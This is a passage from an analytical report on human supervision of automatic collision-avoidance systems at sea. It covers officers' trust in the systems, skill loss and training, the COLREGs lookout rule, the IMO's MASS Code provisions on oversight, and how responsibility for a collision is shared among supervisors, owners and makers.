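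In group interviews afterwards, the navigators called AIM a "buddy", a "co-pilot" and a "thought checker". They saw themselves as making the decisions and using AIM to confirm or challenge their plan. They most valued a function that projected the traffic forward to show where a manoeuvre would lead, assuming the other ships held their course and speed. They all said AIM had no seamanship, by which they mainly meant an overview of how one's own action affects everyone else.

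MacKinnon and colleagues describe, for example, a scenario in which one ship, Alpha, was overtaking another, Charlie, while a third, Bravo, approached head-on from 12 miles away. Alpha and Charlie had land to starboard. AIM advised Alpha to turn to port, arguably against Rule 14. It offered a starboard turn as an alternative, but a turn large enough to clear both ships would have taken Alpha close to shallow water. Most participants instead overtook Charlie on its port side, apparently counting on Bravo's officer to see that Alpha had little room and to turn well to starboard. AIM's main suggestion to Bravo would probably have left Bravo and Alpha too close. The participants' solution was better, provided that Bravo's officer reasoned the same way.

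The navigators' trust depended heavily on the order of events. Those who agreed with AIM's suggestions early in a scenario tolerated later ones they disliked, while those who disagreed early soon dismissed the system, and some called it potentially dangerous. Neither reaction is well calibrated, because an early match in simple traffic is weak evidence of how good the advice will be once the traffic gets complicated. Agreement is also an imperfect test because the officer and the software can both fail to detect the same boat.

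Only three of the 19 were working as watch or senior officers at the time, and seven were students. None initially had a negative view of technical decision support. By contrast, Aylward and colleagues cite a 2018 union survey of almost 1,000 maritime professionals, in which 85 per cent thought that uncrewed, remotely controlled ships threatened safety. The two results are compatible, because an officer can welcome decision support on the bridge and still object to ships without a crew.

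### The Antwerp survey

For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) recruited seafarers and nautical students through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network. Of the 166 people who opened the online survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. Participants looked at chart and AIS images of a clear encounter, said what they would do, and then saw the decision of an AI "maritime assistant" with a simple explanation. They did the same for an ambiguous encounter with four more ships, a fishing boat and a buoy close by.

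Trust scores were nearly the same after the two encounters (p = 0.936). Participants tended to disagree that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about statements expressing confidence in it. Most did not change their intended action after seeing its advice. Trust did not differ significantly by age or time at sea, though the difference between age groups was close to significant in the ambiguous encounter (p = 0.062).

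The survey can't show whether the participants' stable trust reflected sober judgement. The assistant never gave wrong advice, so they may have been right to trust it equally in both encounters. They may also have been rating computer assistants in general rather than this one. The small number of changed decisions is just as ambiguous, because most participants had already chosen what the researchers considered correct, and correct advice gave them no reason to change. Their answers therefore don't reveal whether they would have followed or rejected bad advice.

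The participants also chose to take part and to finish, so the sample may have favoured people interested in the subject. Jirak and colleagues suspect that the still images put some people off, since most who gave up did so within ten minutes.

Trust may look different in a moving encounter. *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation* reports an experiment with 26 participants that covered encounters with a vessel approaching from starboard, as in the crossing example. Trust fluctuated, so a single score taken after an encounter could miss a drop in trust while the supervisor was deciding whether to intervene.

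The written comments in the Antwerp survey are more informative than its scores. Participants thought an assistant could save time and give young officers confidence, but they also feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself" and that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic.

Norwegian officers have similar worries. *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), a doctoral thesis at NTNU, combines observations and interviews on highly automated car ferries with a survey of 2,016 bridge officers. The ferry officers generally trusted their existing automation, and came to trust it when it handled the ship in line with good seamanship. But officers strongly committed to their profession tended to mistrust the safety of future autonomous ships. Officers also raised concerns about loss of competence.

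Good seamanship is a sensible but incomplete guide to whether a system is safe. A system can make smooth, early turns every day and still fail to detect a wooden boat. It can also make a turn that is unfamiliar but safe.

### Is anyone losing skill?

The officers' fear starts from Bainbridge's point that taking over requires practised skill, which people keep by doing the task. Applied to traffic at sea, the rest of the argument runs as follows:

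1. An avoidance system deals with the traffic for the officers.
2. Supervisors therefore get less practice, and their judgement weakens or never develops.
3. The longer a company uses the system, the worse its supervisors become at taking over.

The loss of practice could be large. The ship in an earlier example had ten encounters a day. If three officers share them and each spends 180 days a year at sea, each officer handles about 600 a year. An officer who supervises the automatic system and takes over in one encounter out of 100 would handle about six a year.

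How much this matters depends on whether supervising gives people practice. A supervisor who works out their own answer before looking at the system's plan still exercises judgement 600 times a year, but one who only glances at the plan hardly exercises it. Glancing is a much easier habit to fall into, particularly because people check a system less when it is reliable.

The Chalmers study, the Antwerp survey and the Norwegian thesis all record officers' worries about skill loss. Measuring such a loss would require testing the same navigators before and after months of using an avoidance system, and none of the three did this. The claim that navigators lose skill is therefore an inference, mainly from process control and aviation.

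Evidence from aviation only partly supports the argument that relying on automation erodes skills. In 2014, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where they were. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots who stayed actively engaged while supervising might keep more of those mental skills. The result is worrying for shipping because a ship's supervisor depends much more on judgement than on manual control. However, the researchers did not follow pilots over the years, and an airliner's cockpit is very different from a ship's bridge.

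Evidence that experience helps people take control from automation at sea is also mixed, since gamers did as well as licensed navigators in NTNU's ferry simulator. A company can't tell from that result whether a gamer could have worked out what Bravo's officer was likely to do.

### Two generations of supervisors

An officer who has spent ten years handling traffic knows what a reasonable plan looks like, has met fishing boats that didn't show up on radar, and can compare the system's turn with the one they would have made. If this skill fades, refresher training can build on what the officer once knew. Habit may also lead the officer to take over when the system's plan is safe but unfamiliar.

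An officer who has only ever supervised has no such experience, and may learn what a normal manoeuvre is from the system. If its programmers set a 5-degree limit for head-on meetings, holding course at 15 degrees may look like ordinary seamanship. Such an officer needs to learn to handle traffic for the first time, so a short refresher course won't be enough.

The first supervisors of avoidance systems will mostly have learned their trade on conventional ships. If they do well for five years, their company will have good evidence about experienced officers but very little about their replacements. Cutting traditional training because of those results would be a serious mistake.

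Nearly all the Chalmers participants thought officers still need core navigational knowledge, and most thought that knowing the COLREGs might matter even more with such a tool. MacKinnon and colleagues report that the participants also wanted manufacturers not to market these systems to inexperienced, tired or poorly educated officers. This request is hard to reconcile with the hope expressed in Antwerp that an assistant would help young officers, who lack experience. One compromise would be to have trainees commit to a manoeuvre before the assistant shows its own.

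### Ways to keep in practice

Simulators allow supervisors to practise difficult takeovers without endangering anyone. Instructors can also replay the encounter, which would have helped the officers in the fjord experiment who steered into a close-quarters situation and never noticed. But a simulator can't easily reproduce how rarely a good system fails. If one plan in 100 is bad and each encounter takes 20 minutes, a trainee would need about 33 hours, on average, to meet one bad plan. Instructors therefore have to include far more failures than occur at sea, and a trainee who gets used to them may take over too readily afterwards. Some sessions should contain no failures, and the instructor should score needless takeovers as errors.

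Lynch developed training principles under four headings: forming accurate expectations of the automation, supervising it, processing digital information, and handling faults and recovering the ship. Lynch also drew up behavioural markers, observable actions that an instructor can use to assess how a person and a machine work together. These are more useful than a questionnaire for assessing reliance because they are based on what the trainee does.

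Direct evidence that any such training improves takeovers is still lacking. A project listed in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, will use a bridge simulator to study how operators detect and respond to an automatic system's faulty decisions. According to the project description, evidence from high-risk, real-time maritime work is scarce.

Regular manual watches would keep officers in practice on their own ship. An officer who steered on one watch in ten would handle about 60 encounters a year in addition to the few takeovers. A three-day simulator course with ten encounters a day would provide 30, though an instructor could make every one difficult. If the supervised system is safer than an officer steering alone, however, each manual watch adds some risk. A company could reduce that risk by keeping the system running in the background to give warnings, or by scheduling manual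 watches for quiet water, though officers learn least where there is little traffic. For supervisors ashore, manual watches would mean steering by remote control or spending periods at sea.

A quicker exercise is to have the supervisor state their own manoeuvre before the display shows the system's plan. This takes perhaps half a minute, and a record of the answers would show how often the two disagree and which was right. It would not replace steering, because stating a plan gives no practice in adapting it during the encounter. MacKinnon and colleagues report that the Chalmers participants, who wrote down a plan before each scenario, followed it in 57 per cent of cases, adjusted it moderately in 31 per cent and made a different manoeuvre in 12 per cent.

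### The training convention

The 1978 International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW) sets the minimum standards for officers' training. MacKinnon and colleagues argue that it needs revisiting because it concentrates on technical and operational skills, while officers on highly automated ships will also need to communicate well and adapt to new situations.

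IMO's *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code* reports that the review had identified more than 400 gaps by February 2025 and that member states are now drafting amendments to close them. According to the Nautical Institute's *IMO STCW Review* (2026), delegates at a meeting that ended in March 2026 provisionally agreed to let simulator training ashore replace up to three months of the sea service that officers need for their first certificate. The review resumes in spring 2027, when delegates will discuss which simulators qualify and how much simulator time equals a month at sea. The Nautical Institute expects a final decision no earlier than summer 2030, with adoption late that year.

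Replacing sea time with simulator time could help or harm future supervisors. Three months in a good simulator might contain more difficult encounters than three months on a quiet trade route, but the change might also take real watches away from the generation that will have the fewest of them. It has practical appeal because training berths at sea are scarce. *IMO Sounds Alarm Over Shortage of Training Berths for Future Seafarers* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the IMO is asking shipping companies to provide more. The shortage is not evidence, however, that a simulator teaches the same things as time at sea. None of the other main outcomes that the Nautical Institute lists concerns supervising an avoidance system; they cover mental health, harassment, ballast water and cyber security.

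The MASS Code doesn't fill this gap yet. DNV's *IMO Sub-committee on human element, training and watchkeeping (HTW11)* explains that the IMO expected the code to contain only high-level training provisions, with detailed requirements to follow later. The code adopted in May 2026 is voluntary, and the Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* reports that for now the STCW standards "may be considered" for roles in remote operations centres. According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, a mandatory code is planned to come into force on 1 January 2032. A cadet who starts a four-year course in 2027 would qualify before then, and could be supervising an avoidance system before any binding international standard specifies what a supervisor must be able to do.

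## Who keeps the lookout and who is responsible

A supervised ship may not be keeping a lawful lookout even if its supervisors are well trained and have good displays. Rule 5 of the COLREGs requires every vessel to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing" as well as by all available means. The governments that agreed this wording in 1972 had crews in mind, and lawyers now disagree about whether cameras, microphones and software can satisfy it or whether a person must keep the lookout. The answer also affects who is responsible after a collision, because it is hard to blame a supervisor for not seeing a boat if the law allowed the ship to sail without a human lookout.

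### Sight, hearing and who is using them

The argument that a person must keep the lookout starts from the wording of the rules. Sight and hearing are human senses, and Rule 5 lists them separately from other available means, which suggests that instruments add to the senses and don't replace them. The rule also requires a full appraisal of the situation, which calls for judgement, and Rule 2 measures conduct against the ordinary practice of seamen. The STCW Convention also supports this argument, because it requires officers in charge of a watch to be physically present on the bridge, or in a directly associated location such as the chartroom, at all times.

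The opposing argument is that Rule 5 puts the duty on the vessel and doesn't specify who or what must do the looking. The rule's purpose is to detect danger in time, and a thermal camera that finds an unlit boat at night serves that purpose better than an officer who can't see it. SOLAS, the main convention on ship safety, already requires ships with fully enclosed bridges to use microphones that pick up sound signals outside and relay them to the officer.

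That precedent supports using a person ashore who watches camera pictures and listens to the ship's microphones, because a human still interprets what the equipment picks up. It gives much weaker support to using software with nobody watching, which may overlook a diver's flag and usually can't evaluate a whistle signal. Under the present wording, a remote human lookout seems defensible if the equipment conveys as much as the bridge window would, but a lookout by software alone seems much harder to defend.

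Whether the equipment conveys as much depends on everything between the lens and the operator's screen. The wooden boat in the crossing example is two miles away. If it is six metres long, it spans about 0.09 degrees, five or six times the finest detail that normal eyesight can resolve. A camera with 3,840 pixels across a 60-degree view shows the boat about six pixels wide, which is roughly as good as the eye. Six such cameras cover the whole horizon. If the control room puts all six pictures side by side on one screen 3,840 pixels wide, the boat shrinks to a single pixel, and the lookout can't see it even though a camera recorded it.

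The licensed deck officers surveyed by Hannaford and colleagues opposed adding numerical standards to the COLREGs. If governments follow that advice, "proper look-out" will stay undefined, and a court will decide after an accident whether the cameras were good enough. Makers will have no target to design for, but they also won't be able to comply just by meeting a resolution standard with a camera that salt spray blinds an hour later. Most respondents to the 2018 union survey saw ships with nobody aboard as a threat to safety. Officers' views of a good lookout carry some weight in law because Rule 2 refers to the ordinary practice of seamen, but such opinions don't settle what Rule 5 means.

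### What the MASS Code requires

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) is the first international code for autonomous ships. The Maritime Safety Committee adopted it in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. It is voluntary, so its provisions use "should" throughout. It covers cargo ships subject to SOLAS, but not passenger ferries such as the *Olympia Dream Seto*. It applies to individual automatic functions even when a crew is aboard, so a fully crewed cargo ship that avoids collisions automatically can fall under it.

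The Code doesn't contain the word "lookout", but it says a ship should comply with the COLREGs, which include Rule 5, and that its navigation system should "maintain adequate situational awareness" by continuously monitoring all the information needed for safe navigation. It defines situational awareness by the same three levels psychologists use for people. Supporters of a machine lookout can therefore argue that the IMO now expects software to do what a lookout does. Opponents have the better legal argument, that a voluntary code, which describes itself as supplementary, can't change a treaty. The Code also gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones.

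The provisions on human oversight are more specific.

| Subject | What the Code calls for |
|---|---|
| Crew and remote operators | They can interpret the system's outputs, supervise it, verify its decisions as appropriate, and intervene or override |
| Time and information | "Ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness and take control |
| Override | Simple to operate, independent of the system it controls, and immediate |
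| Master | One human master responsible at any given time, in every mode of operation |
| Master's location | On board if anybody is on board, otherwise on board or ashore |
| Remote operations centre | A certificate for each ship it operates, qualified operators, and control from only one location at a time |
| Records | At least 30 days of data, detailed enough to reconstruct automatic decisions |

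These aims are sensible, but the Code gives no figure for "ample time", and neither does Rule 8. The Code also sets no limit on how many ships one person may supervise. A centre with several ships needs a separate manning document for each and an approved plan for covering all the watches. Adding a second ship may require a review of the assumptions behind the centre's approval. One flag state (the country where a ship is registered) could use these provisions to refuse a plan for six ships per operator, and another could accept it.

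Under one provision, crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" automatic functions without risk to the outcome. The experiments suggest that people can't always do this. Operators with three ferries in the NTNU simulator often failed to take over in time. A related provision rightly calls for watchkeeping duties to be designed to maintain attentiveness, but it doesn't specify how.

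Van de Merwe raised the question of whether the system or the supervisor should detect that the ship has left its operational envelope, and the Code is clearer on this. Under the Code, each automatic system should be able to detect whether it is within its own design limits, and remote operators should also be able to know when conditions on the ship or in the centre fall outside the envelope. Having both checks is better than relying on one, provided that the operator's knowledge doesn't come entirely from the system.

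IMO's text is less clear about avoiding turns that take the ship off its planned route. Under that text, the navigation system shouldn't be able to modify the voyage plan without the master's approval, and should alert the master if circumstances make a deviation necessary. The 40-degree turn in the crossing example takes own ship out of its permitted corridor. If that counts as modifying the plan, the system has to wait for the master's approval, and the arrangement becomes decision support. If it doesn't, the system can turn at once and the master only receives an alert. Flag states could reasonably read the text either way, and their reading determines whether the ship turns if the master doesn't answer.

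According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, the committee put off two other matters that directly affect supervision. Saudi Arabia had proposed adding provisions on how people and automation interact, and the committee deferred the proposal to the trial period that follows adoption. The committee also saw no need at this stage for separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks. Delegation matters because someone else will be watching the system for most of every day, including while the master sleeps.

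### When the Code becomes binding

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) gives 2028 as the year for developing the mandatory version of the Code. The IMO expects to adopt that version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The Maritime Executive reported that the Code was on track to become mandatory as early as 2028, which probably reflects the year set for development. MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) described the Code as voluntary for at least two years.

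Even 2032 is uncertain. In May, several delegations called that date unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group agreed that it was ambitious but kept the 2030 target for adoption. The group also ran out of time to design the trial period, which the IMO calls the experience-building phase. The committee next meets in December 2026 and had decided nothing further as of early October. The IMO's draft tasks for that session include a framework for the trial period, a reporting template and a specification for a shared data store.

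In *The MASS Code*, Ramidi (2026) urges owners to record near misses, false alarms, communications failures and how often people intervene. If the template also had fields for whether each intervention was needed and how much warning the supervisor had, it would begin to supply figures on takeovers that nobody has from ships in service. Counting interventions alone could reward companies whose supervisors never challenge the system.

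### An empty bridge on a quiet sea

The hardest case for both the lookout rule and the Code is a crewed ship whose bridge is empty for part of the voyage. In 2026 the American classification society ABS, the South Korean shipowner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai and its subsidiary Avikus studied this arrangement for open-ocean passages. The system would navigate under set conditions, such as good weather and little traffic, and call an officer if needed.

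The main benefit of leaving the bridge empty, as Kalevi Tervo of ABB argued, is rest. On a 20-day passage, leaving it empty for eight hours a night would spare three watchkeeping officers a total of 160 hours of watch, or about 53 hours each. An officer who has fallen asleep alone on the bridge isn't keeping a lookout either, and that ship's system may not have been designed to work without one.

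Engine rooms offer a precedent, since many ships run theirs unattended at night, under conditions set by SOLAS, with alarms that sound in the engineers' cabins. But an engine room contains known machinery, so its designers can fit a sensor for each fault they expect. A ship at sea can meet objects that nobody has listed, and the system won't sound an alarm for an object it doesn't detect.

The main objection is that the rested officer has to wake up, reach the bridge and understand the traffic. People commonly think slowly for 15 to 30 minutes after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. An officer woken from deep sleep may therefore need much longer than the average of about three minutes that masters reported in Wróbel and colleagues' survey. The next table uses the crossing example, with a 40-degree turn, a closest point of approach (CPA) of one mile, and a minute and a half for deciding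 and manoeuvring.

| Time before the officer can judge the traffic | Distance at which the alarm must sound |
|---|---|
| 3.1 minutes | 4.2 miles |
| 15 minutes | 7.6 miles |
| 30 minutes | 11.8 miles |

A merchant ship with AIS and a strong radar echo is normally detectable at all of these distances, so on a quiet ocean the system can wake the officer in time to deal with it. But if the wooden boat first shows up at two miles, own ship reaches it in ten minutes, while the officer is still half asleep. If the system doesn't avoid small craft by itself, the officer won't be able to do it in time, so the set conditions must restrict the system to waters where small craft are very rare. That is hard to confirm, because a ship's records leave out the boats it failed to detect, and some fishing fleets work far from land.

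Deciding on the conditions is therefore the difficult part. Liam Talbot of the marine engineers' institute IMarEST asks, in the institute's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, which parameters define the limits of a system, how a ship can detect that it is approaching them, and what evidence shows that its fallback is safe. He thinks a code that sets goals can properly leave these questions to industry and regulators. That is reasonable for a trial, but an owner who wants to leave the bridge unattended needs the answers beforehand.

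The arrangement is doubtful under current law. It conflicts with the STCW requirement for an officer to be physically present, and it satisfies Rule 5 only if software can keep the lookout. A sleeping officer also hardly meets the MASS Code's recommendation to be "able and prepared" to take over.

An operator ashore could keep the watch while the ship's officers sleep. IMO's Code allows a flag state to treat a remote operations centre as "directly associated" with the bridge, wording similar to the STCW provision on physical presence. One delegation objected in May that there was too little experience with such centres to decide this. The objection is fair, but a qualified person who is awake and watching would remove the worst weakness of the empty bridge. This would require another salary and a dependable data link. The master would still be responsible while asleep, as masters are today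 when an officer has the watch.

### What makes oversight meaningful

Oversight is meaningful only if the supervisor, whether on the bridge, in bed or ashore, knows enough to judge the system and can change the outcome. A supervisor who doesn't understand the traffic can only guess when to use a working override, and even one who does understand it can't help if there is no time to turn the ship. The MASS Code's "sufficient information" and "ample time" correspond closely to these two conditions.

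In the illustrative time budget, a supervisor at the console needs 3.25 minutes to respond to an alert, so whether one minute's notice is enough depends on what happens after that minute.

| One minute's notice of | Time left until the accident | Can the supervisor change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| A turn that will run over a boat two miles away | 11 minutes | Yes |
| A turn towards shallows a tenth of a mile away | 1.5 minutes | No |
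| A collision | 1 minute | No |

The supervisor has more than enough time to respond to the boat but may not know it is there. The control room with six pictures on one screen would fail the first condition, knowing about the boat, even though it easily meets the second, having time to respond.

Near the shallows, the supervisor could press the override within the minute, before understanding the plan. That might prevent the grounding, but pressing it at every short-notice alert would also cancel many good manoeuvres. The immediate override the Code calls for therefore doesn't amount to meaningful control.

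In the crossing example, the ships collide after 14.1 minutes if the system does nothing. To pass half a mile clear by turning 60 degrees, own ship has to turn by 10.6 minutes, when the ships are still a mile apart. A supervisor who needs 3.25 minutes to understand the situation must therefore get the alert nearly seven minutes before the collision. If the alert comes with one minute left, the ships are about 520 metres apart and will collide before the supervisor has understood the situation.

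### Whether to blame the supervisor

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan, Morgan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between different senses of responsibility and applies them to a fatal collision between an autonomous ship and a crewed vessel. Being responsible can mean having helped to cause the event, having a duty as part of one's job, being legally liable, or deserving moral blame. A person can be responsible in one sense but not another, so someone may have had a duty to prevent the collision without deserving blame for it.

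Suppose that in the crossing example, own ship's system fails to give way, an alarm sounds one minute before impact, and a seafarer on the westbound ship dies. The supervisor's job was to prevent this, but the system's failure was the more direct cause, and the supervisor at most failed to stop it from causing the collision. Liability depends on national law, and moral blame depends on what the supervisor knew and could have done.

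The argument against blaming the supervisor is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. The supervisor had 60 seconds for a task that takes more than three minutes, and a more careful person would have had the same result. Blame can also leave the problem unfixed, because if the inquiry stops at the supervisor, the company can replace that person and leave the alarm set to one minute. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure of the wider system, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

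The late alarm alone should not excuse the supervisor. It came with one minute to go, but the westbound ship had been in view for at least 13 minutes. A supervisor with one ship, a clear picture and nothing else to do could have noticed the steady bearing well before the alarm. If they were on the phone, the late alarm doesn't explain why they failed to act. Excusing everyone who receives a late alarm would also give supervisors a reason to wait for alarms instead of keeping a lookout.

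A supervisor who knew that the alarm gave only one minute's warning, and accepted the watch without telling anyone, may also be at fault, because they had a chance to change the outcome before the voyage began. This argument is stronger against a master, who has the authority to refuse to use the system, than against a junior operator who could lose their job by complaining.

The fairest test of blame is whether a competent person with the same screens, workload and training would have recognised the danger in time to act. An attentive supervisor with one ship probably would have. A supervisor whose company schedule required inspecting six ships in turn, for ten minutes each, might not have looked at this one before the alarm. The second supervisor shouldn't bear the blame, even though both were formally responsible for the ship and both had a minute's notice.

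The MASS Code doesn't apply this test. It makes the master responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, which ensures that somebody has authority and that other ships and ports know whom to deal with. This rule shouldn't be read as assigning blame. The Code also calls for the master to have the means to intervene when necessary, and a master who lacked them has a good argument that others failed first.

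### The owner's share and the maker's

Ramidi lists six parties who may influence an outcome: the master, the remote operator, the automation provider, the ship manager, the software integrator and the communications supplier. He proposes that companies draw up a map showing who may change the voyage plan, override the system and authorise operation in a degraded mode. This would prevent much confusion during an emergency. But a company could use the map to make the supervisor responsible for every decision without allowing enough time to make them.

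Responsibility should instead follow the ability to prevent the accident, including the ability to prevent it months earlier.

| What went wrong | Who should bear most of the responsibility |
|---|---|
| A supervisor with one ship and a clear view was on the phone | The supervisor, and the owner as employer |
| The supervisor had too many ships to watch | The owner, who chose the staffing |
| The owner used the system in fog, outside its approved limits | The owner |
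| The system missed a ship in conditions for which the maker had declared it suitable | The maker |
| The alarm gave one minute's notice | Whoever chose the setting |

The last case is the most likely to end in a dispute. The maker may have set the default notice at one minute, the owner may have accepted it to reduce false alarms, and the flag state may have approved both. The owner can't reasonably plead ignorance, because the Code calls for ample time and anybody can compare one minute with the time a takeover needs. The maker has a better defence if it told the owner how much notice supervisors needed in tests. It has a much worse one if it ran no such tests but advertised that one person could supervise several ships.

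Civil claims would probably start with the shipowners. Under the 1910 Collision Convention, which many maritime countries follow, each owner pays in proportion to their ship's fault. The westbound ship's owner may also bear a share, since Rule 17 required that ship to act once own ship could no longer avoid the collision alone. Own ship's owner could then seek compensation from the maker under their contract or product liability law. The contract may limit what the maker owes, so the owner may bear a loss that the maker could have prevented.

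A system can also fail without anyone having been negligent. Under the 1910 convention, those who suffer damage in an accidental collision bear it themselves. The family of the dead seafarer might then have no claim against own ship under the convention, although its system steered into the collision. Strict liability would make the owner pay without proof of fault, and IMO's report records a suggestion that it could apply to ships with higher levels of autonomy. The adopted Code contains no liability rules, and IMO's Legal Committee has its own programme of work on autonomous ships.

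The case for strict liability is that the owner profits from the ship, can insure it, and is easier for a bereaved family to identify than the supplier of one piece of software. The case against is that an owner who pays whatever happens has less to gain in court from proving that the crew was careful, and a maker who isn't directly liable has less reason to improve the product. Both objections are weaker if the owner can recover compensation from the maker for a defect. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable, without proof of negligence, for deaths and injuries caused by defects. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for business, such as a cargo ship.

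Any of these claims depends on records showing when the system first detected the westbound ship, what it decided, when it raised the alarm and what the supervisor could see at each moment. The Code calls for logs that can reconstruct automatic decisions and remote operations, but it doesn't specifically require a recording of the operator's screen. Without one, an inquiry could establish that a boat was six pixels wide in the camera image but not that it was only one pixel wide on the operator's screen.
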